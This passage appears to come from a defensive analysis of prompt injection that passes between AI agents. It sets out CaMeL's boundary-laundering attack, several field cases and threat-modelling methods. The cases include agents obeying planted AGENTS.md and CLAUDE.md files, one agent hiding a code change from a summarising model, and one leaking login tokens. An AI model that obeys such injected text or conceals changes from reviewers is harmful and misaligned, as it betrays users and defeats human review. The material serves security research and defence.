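CaMeL protects a single agent by trusting the user's request and treating everything else as data. But in a group of agents, one agent's "user" is often another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this breaks the protection.

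They built a system of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack, a workplace chat service. An instruction hidden in the applicant database asked for a copy to go to an outside email address. The attack proceeded as follows:

- The database agent fetched the records. Its planner never saw them, so its plan didn't change.
- The orchestrator had the records summarised by its quarantined model. Its planner never saw the summary, so its plan didn't change either.
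- The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a message telling the notification agent what to send.
- The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treated as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. It is the clearest demonstration in these studies that safe components can form an unsafe system, since each agent followed its own rules.

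A more general proof covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each one calls those below it as tools. If there are at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data, at least one possible user request lets that data affect an agent's plan, though not every request necessarily does. The proof assumes that users can ask the agents to combine their tools freely.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and values, which the planner can use by name but can't read. The interpreter rejects any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The values keep the record of their origin as they pass between agents.

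For a benchmark, the team divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents. They made 949 attack attempts against each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
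| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped most attacks, and those that still succeeded all did so through boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks weren't written to exploit the boundary, so the 0.2% figure doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who knows about the boundary. The result for unprotected GPT-5.5 shows only that the model resisted this set of attacks.

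On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. A company that already accepts the reduction from CaMeL would therefore lose little more by also protecting the connections between agents.

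Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies on tool arguments. They measured whether untrusted text could add a step to the plan, but not whether it could put a false value into a legitimate step. If the shop's program extracted an amount and an account number from the email and passed them to the payment tool, multi-CaMeL without these policies would still pay the £900. Its design can carry the labels a payment policy would need, but the shop would have to write the policy.

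### The latest results, and who uses these designs

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a newer test on false values. The test began with 40 standard AgentDojo cases, none of which succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, even without a defence. The team then generated 40 variants that stay close to the subject of the user's task, take effect only under a stated condition, and change the content of a call or reply without adding a tool call. An example is an instruction to report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500.

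| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 40 | Not compared here |
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| PromptArmor, a model that removes injected instructions | 3 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| A small text classifier | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

With so few cases, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is too large to be chance. PromptArmor looks like the better choice on this test alone. However, the variants weren't written to evade any particular defence. An attacker who knows that a filter is present can keep rewording the text, whereas CaMeL's control over the plan doesn't depend on the wording.

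Some of CaMeL's performance loss may come from how developers describe their tools. Its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

Companies have borrowed from these designs, though full deployments appear to be uncommon. Google says that Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a safety component, is partly inspired by Dual LLM and CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic accompanies Chrome's automatic browsing feature, reads only a description of each proposed action, and can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal. But Chrome's main planning model still reads web pages, which Dual LLM and CaMeL are designed to prevent, so the critic checks the planner's output without fully separating the planner from web content. Ten months after CaMeL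 appeared, NeuralTrust, a security vendor with an interest in the question, wrote that convincing real-world implementations remained limited.

### Where the trust boundaries lie

A trust boundary is a line on a system diagram across which nobody should rely on data without a check. A simple diagram of the refund application might have one such line, between the customer's email and the mail reader. These experiments give reasons to draw several more inside the application:

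- **Where output becomes instructions.** The line belongs wherever text from one model enters the part of another's prompt that holds its task. In the shop, the ticket crosses it when the refund agent receives it as a job to do. The attack on three CaMeL agents succeeded at this point.
- **Where a claim of approval leads to an action.** A ticket that says "approved by staff" is only text. The payment tool needs a record that the models can't write, such as a grant in AGATE's ledger.
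- **Where an outside value fills an argument.** The amount and the account number each need a check of their own, even when the refund itself is a normal step. Permission to use the payment tool doesn't settle where the money may go.
- **Where one session stores text for another.** AGATE holds changes to protected memory files as drafts until an operator approves them, but this covers only supported ways of writing. An agent might make the same change through a command line that the gate doesn't monitor.
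- **Around the keys and rules.** In Safin and colleagues' test, possession of the signing key made the token worthless. An agent that could edit the policy would defeat the other check too. Zhang and colleagues tried to test whether an agent could reach AGATE's own files, but the test used a default path that didn't match the installation, so the real files went untested.

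## Reports from deployed systems

Most of the researchers who ran these experiments built the systems they attacked. Others have found ways for injected instructions to pass between components in products that companies already sell or run, and in one case a real attacker tried to use one.

### A support ticket in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software for help desks and other office work, and its Now Assist platform adds AI agents that can call on one another. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, got these agents to show a confidential ticket to a user who had no right to read it.

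Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads support tickets and summarises them. The other can read, create and update records. The attack went as follows:

1. A user who could open tickets, but not read other people's, opened one and wrote an instruction in its description field. It told any agent reading the ticket to copy in the text of a confidential ticket first, and to find other agents if it couldn't do this alone.
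2. An administrator set the ticket-reading agent to work on the new ticket.
3. Now Assist's orchestrator, which searches for agents suited to a task, supplied the record-editing agent.
4. The text of the confidential ticket ended up in the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

The attacker used the record-editing agent's ability to change a ticket and the administrator's right to read the confidential one. By default, Now Assist agents act with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the text they read. Under Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, the agents would have had only the attacker's privileges and couldn't have opened the confidential ticket.

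ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, on a system set up for outgoing email, to email the contents of records to an outside recipient.

Three defaults let the agents reach each other. The standard language model supports agent discovery, agents deployed to the same assistant automatically join one team, and publishing an agent makes it discoverable to its team. But AppOmni says these attacks work only when the agents' tools run without a person's approval. One setting makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does, but it is off by default.

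The number of exposed customers therefore depends on how many let powerful tools run unsupervised, and nobody has published that figure. Costello told The Hacker News that organisations which don't examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk". His test shows that some configurations are vulnerable, but not how common they are.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello agrees that this isn't a bug in the AI. This leaves the fix to customers, who can require approval for powerful tools and divide their agents into teams that each do one job. With separate teams, an agent that only reads tickets couldn't find one that edits them, so the injection couldn't pass between them. AppOmni accepts that an attacker whose injection succeeds could still misuse agents on the same team. Neither company has reported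 a real attack carried out this way.

### Servers that fetch any address

Syed Anas Mohiuddin's findings, mentioned earlier in connection with protocol pivoting, mostly concern an older kind of flaw. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on an update Mohiuddin published in October. According to Mohiuddin, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. He also says that five US federal servers still have open findings, including one that deals with veterans' claims.

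The flaw is server-side request forgery. A server accepts an address, or part of one, and sends a request there without checking where it leads. An outsider can then use the server to reach systems inside an organisation's network.

The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to data. An agent calls one of its web tools with a path, the part of an address that follows the site's name. A crafted path could make the site reply with a redirect to another address, such as an internal service. The toolbox followed redirects without checking them, so an attacker could use the toolbox server's network access.

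The CVE Program's public vulnerability record, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), rates the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and credits Mohiuddin. According to the record, the crafted path could come from a malicious prompt in the data or from an attacker, so an attacker who can call the toolbox directly can exploit the flaw without an injection.

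| | The software flaw | An injection that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The server follows an address to an internal system | The agent puts an attacker's address in a tool call |
| What the attacker needs | A way to send the server a crafted value | Text that the agent will read and obey |
| What fixes it | Checking every destination before sending a request | Nothing completely; limits on the agent's actions reduce the harm |
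| What Google's score covers | This flaw | Not the chance that an agent obeys |

The score is based on an attack that requires no privileges and no action by a user. An injection would also require the attacker to get text to a suitable agent and the agent to follow it, so the score is a poor measure of how dangerous the whole chain is. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* gives a much lower score, 2.7, for a flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7, which fixed it in September.

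Google's fixes run on the server. They add lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding, a trick in which a site's name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one afterwards. An injected agent can still ask the repaired toolbox for an internal address, but the toolbox should reject the request. Like the policy oracle in Safin and colleagues' experiment, this check doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction.

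Press accounts make the findings sound more like the refund chain than the public record supports. The iXBT article and Infobae describe one agent receiving a malicious instruction and passing it to another as a normal task. Stanciuc's account and Google's vulnerability record describe a hop from an agent to a tool, and neither describes one agent deceiving another at Google or JPMorgan. Mohiuddin's preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, presents scenarios in which an attack passes from MCP to A2A, but the five fixes don't confirm that anyone carried out such an attack on those organisations' systems.

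In May, Mohiuddin argued that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. JPMorgan's case fits the prediction. Its developers adapted a documentation server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, but their version had two tools that fetched content. One checked the site against an approved list, and the other fetched any address it received.

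That the mistake recurs shows it is easy to make, but request forgery also has a long history in ordinary web software. To show that MCP makes request forgery more likely, Mohiuddin would need to count the servers he examined that didn't have the flaw, and compare the MCP servers with similar services that don't use MCP.

### A software library that rewrites an agent's instructions

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a longer chain in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Developers use AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents about a project's structure and conventions. Codex treats these files as trusted, so anyone who can change one can instruct the agent.

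NVIDIA's red team, whose job is to attack systems in order to find weaknesses, simulated an attack through a dependency, a library of outside code that a project uses. The project was a small program that printed a greeting, and the developer asked Codex to change the wording. The attack then passed through several components:

- When the library ran, it checked whether it was inside Codex's environment and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md file.
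- Codex read the file, which told it to ignore the developer's request and add a five-minute delay to the program without mentioning it.
- Codex added the delay, along with a comment asking any model that summarised the change to leave the delay out.
- The comment then reached the model that writes summaries for the people who review code changes.

The attack used Codex's ability to edit the project and propose a change for the developer to accept. Codex's internet access was off, so the attack didn't depend on the agent contacting the attacker. The step from Codex to the summarising model fits the definition of compositional injection most closely, because one model's output contained an instruction for another. The summarising model can't alter the program, but a reviewer who relies on its summary might approve a change without noticing the delay.

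According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This is a strong argument about permissions, because the library was already running code in the project's environment, which NVIDIA calls the key prerequisite. A library that can overwrite AGENTS.md could probably edit the program too.

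The argument is weaker on detection. The developer's own agent made the harmful change and submitted it under a description of the work the developer had requested. The change would also stay in the program after the developer removed the library. A fair test would compare how often reviewers notice this kind of change and one that a library makes directly. NVIDIA didn't report such a test, so the extra danger is plausible but unmeasured.

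NVIDIA recommends fixing the exact version of each dependency, restricting who can change AGENTS.md, and watching for unexpected edits. These measures act before the agent reads the file. NVIDIA also recommends two of its own products, a scanner and a set of guardrails for language models.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, blocked a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file that was aimed at Codex and disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. The attempt did not require a compromised library.

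Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the researchers assume that a browser downloaded it from a compromised site. A website can save a file there without a click or permission, and Bleeping Computer, a security news site, checked a demonstration in which a web page saved a harmless file this way.

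Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security then reproduced the attack. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and installed the package. They report that this worked in more than 90% of attempts. In most tests they used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

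The file's dull style seems to have helped the attack. The file was 13 kilobytes long and read like routine guidance, whereas Codex refused a short request to install the package. Routine wording was also associated with more successful attacks in AGATE's records.

So far this is an indirect injection, since Codex read the attacker's file and acted on it. It becomes compositional when Codex writes the attacker's command into settings that apply to the whole computer. Later sessions load those settings and run the command in any project, even if they never read the original file. In Unit 42's test on an Amazon Bedrock agent, mentioned earlier, session summaries carried the attacker's instructions into later sessions in the same way.

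Weizman and Samet also wrote a different attack for Anthropic's Claude Code, using its equivalent file, CLAUDE.md. The file presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. The change redirected the agent's requests, each containing the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. With a captured token, they could take over the user's account without running any code on the user's computer.

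Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. In about a fifth, the file also got it to start a helper agent, which immediately connected through the researchers' server and let them run code in the same session. In that version, the instruction passed from a file through one agent's settings to another agent. The success rates for Codex and Claude Code aren't a fair comparison of the two products, because the attacks differed in their goals and text.

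Forever Security, which found this attack, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since coding agents follow instruction files by design. Neither company's reply is the source of that view. OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA doesn't cover this case, because the attacker needs only a text file in the right folder and doesn't have to be running code on the machine already.

Because of that difference, checking dependencies wouldn't catch the file, and an operating system's warnings about downloaded programs don't apply to plain text. The researchers advise users not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they didn't write. They also suggest checking the agent's settings for unfamiliar commands or server addresses, which matters because deleting the original file would leave the altered settings in place.

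### Counts from the field

A few security companies have begun to count malicious instructions outside the laboratory. OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, agent skills and packages from two large code libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives these results for the components that OX flagged as suspicious:

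| What OX found | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

These percentages are of flagged components only. If OX had flagged 100 of 10,000 servers, for example, 22% would mean 22 servers, or 0.22% of the total. Injected instructions are therefore a substantial part of what OX considers suspicious, but the figures don't measure how likely a developer is to install a server that contains them.

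OX also found that 44% of the skills contained instructions to send data out. This is higher than the share with prompt injection or tool poisoning, so OX must count some of these instructions separately. Some skills have a legitimate reason to send data, so assessing an instruction also requires considering the purpose and destination.

OX found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, so a customer couldn't verify the code behind the tool. It also reports that 82%, presumably of the malicious servers only, were malicious in the first version it saw. Comparing a new version with an older, clean one would not have exposed those servers.

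Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports Forever Security's finding that half of the company's customers at least sometimes start an agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. A quarter of the agent sessions that the company measured opened a real web browser. A browsing agent could save a malicious file and later read it without a person handling the file.

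These figures suggest that the conditions for the attack are common among Forever Security's customers, who may not resemble other users. They don't show how many of those folders contained a malicious file, and 1,300 starts could be a large or a tiny share of all sessions.

OX counted places where an attack could enter, and Forever Security counted situations in which an agent could read a planted file. Neither company counted how often an instruction passed from one component to another. To measure compositional injection, someone would have to follow the same text through an application's records, from the component that first read it to the action it caused. That would require taint labels or records that serve the same purpose.

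### How far the cases can be trusted

One successful test proves that a path exists in a particular configuration, but like the laboratory success rates, it doesn't show how common such paths are. The cases also come from people who were looking for attacks and published what worked, so they don't show how many products resisted.

Several of the finders sell defences against what they found. Costello built AgentGuard, AppOmni's product for monitoring agents, and his account of the ServiceNow attack recommends it. This gives a company reason to choose alarming examples, but it doesn't make a test false, and other parties have confirmed parts of each case:

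| Case | Finder's interest | What someone else confirmed | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow ticket | AppOmni sells agent monitoring | ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour | None reported |
| Google's MCP Toolbox | Mohiuddin is an independent researcher | Google fixed the flaw and credited him | None known in July 2026 |
| Codex and a malicious library | NVIDIA offers a scanner and guardrails | OpenAI acknowledged the report | None; the red team simulated it |
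| File in the Downloads folder | Forever Security sells agent monitoring | Bleeping Computer checked that a web page can save a file there | One attempt, which the company blocked |

Vendors also have an interest in calling a behaviour intended, because they then don't have to issue a security fix and the customer has to change the configuration instead. ServiceNow's and OpenAI's replies may both be technically right and still leave users with a risk they didn't know they had accepted.

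The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence that none have happened. In the ServiceNow case, the agents worked in the background with the administrator's privileges, so an investigator might see only an authorised user's agents reading and updating tickets. The one real attempt was discovered because Forever Security's software was on the machine and the file named a package already known to be malicious. Blocking such packages is routine, and the researchers looked into where the instruction had come from only afterwards. If the file had named a package not yet known to be malicious, it might have gone unnoticed.

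## Threat modelling from a system diagram

Costello, NVIDIA's red team and Forever Security all found their attacks in products that were already available. Threat modelling is a way to find attacks during design, while it is still easy to move a permission or add a check. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes it as a structured, repeatable process for finding and reducing a system's security risks. The team answers four questions: what it is building, how that could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the response is good enough.

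### Drawing the system

To set out what they are working on, analysts often draw a data-flow diagram. It has five kinds of symbol:

- An outside party is a person or system that the designers don't control, such as the customer.
- A process receives data and does something with it. The three models and the payment tool are processes.
- A data store keeps data for later, like a database of tickets.
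- A data flow is an arrow that shows data moving between any of these.
- A trust boundary is the line described earlier, which crosses one or more flows.

A real shop would probably keep its tickets in a database until the refund agent was ready for them. With that addition, the refund application looks like this:

customer → mail reader → triage model → ticket database → refund agent → payment tool

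The analyst has to decide where to draw the trust boundaries on the diagram. One analyst might draw a single line between the customer and everything on the shop's servers. Another might draw a line wherever permissions change, separating the refund agent from the mail reader, which has no permissions. The choice affects the result because analysts often examine only the flows that cross a boundary.

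Agents also make the arrows harder to draw because they choose their next steps while running. A flow may not exist until a model creates it, as when ServiceNow's orchestrator found a second agent to finish a task. The diagram therefore has to show every flow an agent could create, including those the designers never intended.

### Four tests

To find a compositional injection, a method has to pass four tests:

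- Internal flows: does it examine text that passes between the application's own components?
- Output trust: does it treat a model's output as no more trustworthy than the model's inputs?
- Whole path: does it follow text over several hops, including through a database or memory?
- Final authority: does it reach the permission that the last component uses?

A method can pass some of these and still miss the kettle refund. For example, a method that examines the ticket but treats the triage model as trustworthy will find nothing wrong.

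### STRIDE applied to each element

STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is a checklist of six threats: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining a permission one shouldn't have). In the element-by-element version, an analyst considers the threats that apply to each symbol in the diagram, based on its type. In the usual chart, all six apply to processes, spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows.

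The refund diagram has one outside party, four processes, one store and five flows, which makes 44 combinations to consider. These are the entries closest to the attack:

| Element | Threat an analyst would probably list | Why it misses the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing: someone writes in another customer's name | The attacker can write in their own name |
| Mail reader | Tampering: hidden text distorts the summary | The entry stops at a bad summary |
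| Summary, as a flow | Tampering: an intruder alters it on the way | It arrives exactly as the mail reader wrote it |
| Ticket database | Tampering: an intruder edits a ticket | The triage model writes the ticket with its normal access |
| Refund agent | Elevation of privilege: someone obtains a refund without authority | The entry doesn't show how a stranger reaches the agent |
| Payment tool | Spoofing: another program poses as the refund agent | The call really does come from the refund agent |

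The list includes both ends of the attack, the hidden text and the unauthorised refund, but not the connection between them. An analyst would probably rate the hidden text as minor, because the mail reader has no permissions. The unauthorised refund looks serious but unlikely, because no outsider can contact the refund agent. A skilled analyst may still see the connection, but the procedure doesn't require them to look for it.

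Christian Schneider (2026) describes a similar gap in *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the security conference TROOPERS. The talk's example is a flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft's Copilot. Hidden text in an email could make Copilot put private data into an image's address, and the user's browser would then send the data out when it loaded the image. Schneider argues that the email intake, document retrieval, model access and tool connections would each have passed a review. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

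### STRIDE applied to each flow

Analysts can also apply STRIDE to one flow at a time, considering the sender, the message and the receiver together. The most useful category here is elevation of privilege, which occurs when the sender gets the receiver to do something the sender is not allowed to do.

| Flow | What the sender could gain |
|---|---|
| Email to mail reader | Control over the summary, but no permissions |
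| Summary to triage model | The ability to open a ticket |
| Ticket to database | Nothing new, since the triage model may already write there |
| Ticket to refund agent | A payment from the shop |
| Call to payment tool | The movement of money, which is the agent's job to request |

This pass finds the step where authority increases most. The triage model can't pay refunds, but it can write a ticket that makes the refund agent pay one. So the method passes the test of final authority, and also that of internal flows if the analyst examines every arrow.

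It can still fail the other two. The ticket appears to come from the shop's own database, or the triage model behind it, and an analyst may not expect a false refund request from either. The customer wrote the important words three flows earlier, and the row for the ticket has no field for recording that.

The analyst could fix this with a small addition, writing the least trusted source beside each flow and copying it to the next one, following the integrity rule described earlier. The row for the ticket would then show that a customer can get a payment from the shop, which is the kettle attack. But if the analyst drew only one trust boundary, around the shop's servers, and examined only the flows that cross it, they would never examine the ticket.

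### A healthcare system with eight trust boundaries

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) shows how much depends on this choice. It analyses the design of a healthcare assistant that uses patient records, outside services and an LLM. An orchestrator plans tasks, calls the other services and stores intermediate data.

In earlier work on this design, they applied STRIDE to each element and drew eight trust boundaries around zones with different privileges, including the user, the orchestrator, the outside services and the connection to the LLM. They treated flows across a boundary as possible attack paths and assumed flows within one were secure because the components trusted each other.

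Suppose an outside translation service returns a patient's message with a hidden instruction in it. The message crosses a boundary on its way into the orchestrator, so the analysis covers that flow. One part of the orchestrator may then store the message, and another may read it back to build a prompt. These two flows don't cross a boundary, so the analysis assumes they are secure. The prompt crosses another boundary on its way to the LLM, but by then it comes from the orchestrator rather than the translation service.

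Eight boundaries are still much better than one. The assumption would do more damage in the refund application if an analyst put all three models in a single zone, because the analysis would then omit the summary and the ticket and cover only the incoming email and the outgoing payment. The attack on three CaMeL agents described earlier also relied on one agent treating another's message as trustworthy.

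### What attack trees recover

Nagaraja and Bahsi's main contribution in the 2026 study is a set of attack trees. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and works backwards through the steps needed to reach it. Some steps are alternatives, joined by OR, while others must all happen, joined by AND. For the kettle refund, the goal would be a £900 payment to the attacker, which requires all of these:

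- the mail reader includes the request in its summary
- the triage model copies the request into a ticket
- the refund agent treats the ticket as authorised
- the payment tool accepts the agent's call

This tree follows the whole path because the analyst started from the payment and had to explain how it could happen.

The healthcare trees show some of the threats that the boundaries hid. Under the goal of interfering with medical procedures, one branch covers instructions hidden in translations or in a knowledge base. Another covers false tasks and poisoned memory inside the orchestrator, where the diagram treated flows as secure. The risk of unauthorised procedures, in which a later agent or service acts on poorly checked model output, is the closest match to a compositional injection.

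However, the trees mostly treat an attack inside the orchestrator as the work of an intruder. Nagaraja and Bahsi write that attackers often need internal access or a foothold in the network for these attacks. A compositional injection needs neither, because the application carries the injected text inside as part of its normal operation.

The scoring also pushes longer paths down the list. Each risk gets a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5, and the likelihood usually comes from the easiest path:

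| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The likelihood score for misdiagnosis is based on direct prompt injection. Interfering with the orchestrator scores only 2 or 3, partly because the attacker would need to know how it routes tasks. This is reasonable for an intruder who wants to reorder tasks, but the customer with the kettle doesn't need to know that a triage model exists. Each model passes the request on in normal operation, so a longer path doesn't always require a more skilled attacker.

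The study reports detailed results for only one of its three goals, and leaves out the one about leaking patient records. Review by outside experts is planned for future work. The trees show that analysts can describe these paths, but not that other analysts using the same method would find them.

A tree in Schneider's talk is closer to the refund case. It describes a customer service system with four agents: one talks to customers, one looks up information, one can change accounts and pay refunds, and one supervises. The agent that talks to customers passes a hidden instruction from a support ticket to the agent that pays refunds, which treats the sender as authoritative. The supervisor records the result as legitimate because every agent followed the communication rules.

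An attack tree is useful only if the goals at its top are well chosen. To find them, Schneider suggests imagining each agent as an adversary and listing the goals it would have. This can also reveal attacks that no outsider could carry out directly.

Schneider also recommends putting numbers on the tree's branches. In the talk's example, one control blocks about 85% of injections and another about 70%. If the controls fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of injections get past both. If every injection that beats the stronger control also beats the weaker one, 15% do. As with the hop arithmetic described earlier, multiplying the rates understates the risk when the controls share weaknesses.

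### Two kinds of tampering in an agent's code

Zhang, Li and colleagues (June 2026) used STRIDE to decide where to look in the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. Their audit, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined the agent's runtime, the ordinary software that builds prompts, reads the model's replies, runs tools and saves memory.

Zhang, Li and colleagues drew boundaries where data from outside the runtime's control can lead to a privileged action. This gave three boundaries: where the user's input enters, where the agent's core hands work to a tool or skill, and where the agent contacts the network. The second lies entirely inside the application, where all the software runs with the same permissions, so an analyst who drew boundaries only where permissions change would miss it.

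At each boundary, they identified the data an attacker could control, the privileged operation that followed, and the piece of code in between. They left out denial of service, which is hard to find by reading code, and repudiation, which mainly concerns logs. The other four threats became five categories because they split tampering in two:

- In prompt handling, untrusted text enters a prompt or memory as if it were a trusted instruction. The code to inspect is the part that builds prompts or writes to memory.
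- In tool execution, untrusted data influences a command, a file path or the loading of a skill. The code to inspect is the part that starts tools, known as the dispatcher.

They separated the two because the code and the typical mistakes differ, so a rule written for one wouldn't catch the other. The kettle attack passes through both places. The ticket first enters the refund agent's prompt, and then the amount and account number enter a call to the payment tool. A single entry for tampering at the refund agent could lead an analyst to check one place and forget the other.

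The team turned the categories into rules for two programs that search code for flaws, Semgrep and CodeQL. They tested the rules on 217 published OpenClaw flaws that they had not used to write them:

| Program | Flaws found with existing rules | Flaws found with the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

This is the strongest measured result among the studies in this section, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of STRIDE, because the team wrote the rules by studying 229 earlier flaws in the same project and might have written similar ones without a threat model. The figures also don't show how well the rules would work on other agents. An early trial on current code produced many false alarms that people had to sort through by hand.

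Each rule looks for a mistake, such as a missing check, at a single boundary. The rules could flag code that puts a ticket into a prompt unchecked, but they wouldn't trace the ticket back through two models to a customer. Zhang, Li and colleagues recognise the general problem, writing that an agent can be unsafe even when every component is correct.

### A seventh letter

Several researchers argue that STRIDE needs new categories for AI. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds the letter A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe tool use. It also automates the analysis by having three models that can read images examine a system diagram and a fourth model combine their findings into one list.

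Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on most of about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found poisoned context in the reasoning component and unsafe tool use in the component that runs tools.

The paper concludes that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but it gives no accuracy figure. Its evaluation consists of example outputs and charts of how well the models fitted the data during training. The charts show signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to do as well on new ones. The paper also doesn't compare ASTRIDE with analysts using ordinary STRIDE on the same diagrams.

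For the refund application, the new letter would probably add prompt injection at the mail reader and unsafe tool use at the refund agent. The element-by-element pass already listed both problems, as tampering and elevation of privilege. The new names are clearer and could help an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection, but they still don't show that the two problems are parts of the same attack.

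*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but changes what they cover. For example, tampering includes contaminated training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. The second change could make the kettle attack harder to find, because the refund agent doesn't have to break any rules to pay a refund on a ticket in the usual format. An analyst who looked only for jailbreaking would not ask whose authority the payment uses, which is the more useful question.

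*STRIDE-AI* also recommends marking "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram and building attack trees. These steps may help more than the new definitions, provided the analyst also marks boundaries between the application's own models.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, divides the system in a different way. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that STRIDE is a good starting point but doesn't explicitly consider how several agents affect each other. MAESTRO sorts threats into seven layers:

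1. foundation models
2. data operations, including databases and retrieval
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications

Each layer has its own list of threats. The ecosystem layer's list includes misused tools, manipulated goals and agents that impersonate others. The lists are much longer than STRIDE's and cover problems that a software engineer might not think of, such as poisoned data in a monitoring system.

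The layers don't separate the components that matter most in the refund application. The mail reader, the triage model and the refund agent are built from the same kinds of parts, so they span the same layers. The ticket passes from one agent to another without obviously moving between layers, so an analyst could work through all seven layers and never examine it.

*MAESTRO*, a playbook based on OWASP's guidance, also tells analysts to look for threats that cross layers. This would help when an attacker's text is stored in a database and later leads an agent to misuse a tool, because the attack crosses from the data layer to the ecosystem layer. It would help less with a message that goes straight from one agent to another.

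The support for MAESTRO comes mainly from worked examples, which show that people can use it but not that they find more threats with it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* applies it to messages between agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies it to a network-monitoring agent and argues that STRIDE and similar methods can't follow a threat through memory, planning and tools. That is a fair criticism of element-by-element STRIDE, but an analyst can follow such a threat with STRIDE by putting memory on the diagram and copying labels from flow to flow.

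### OWASP's guidance

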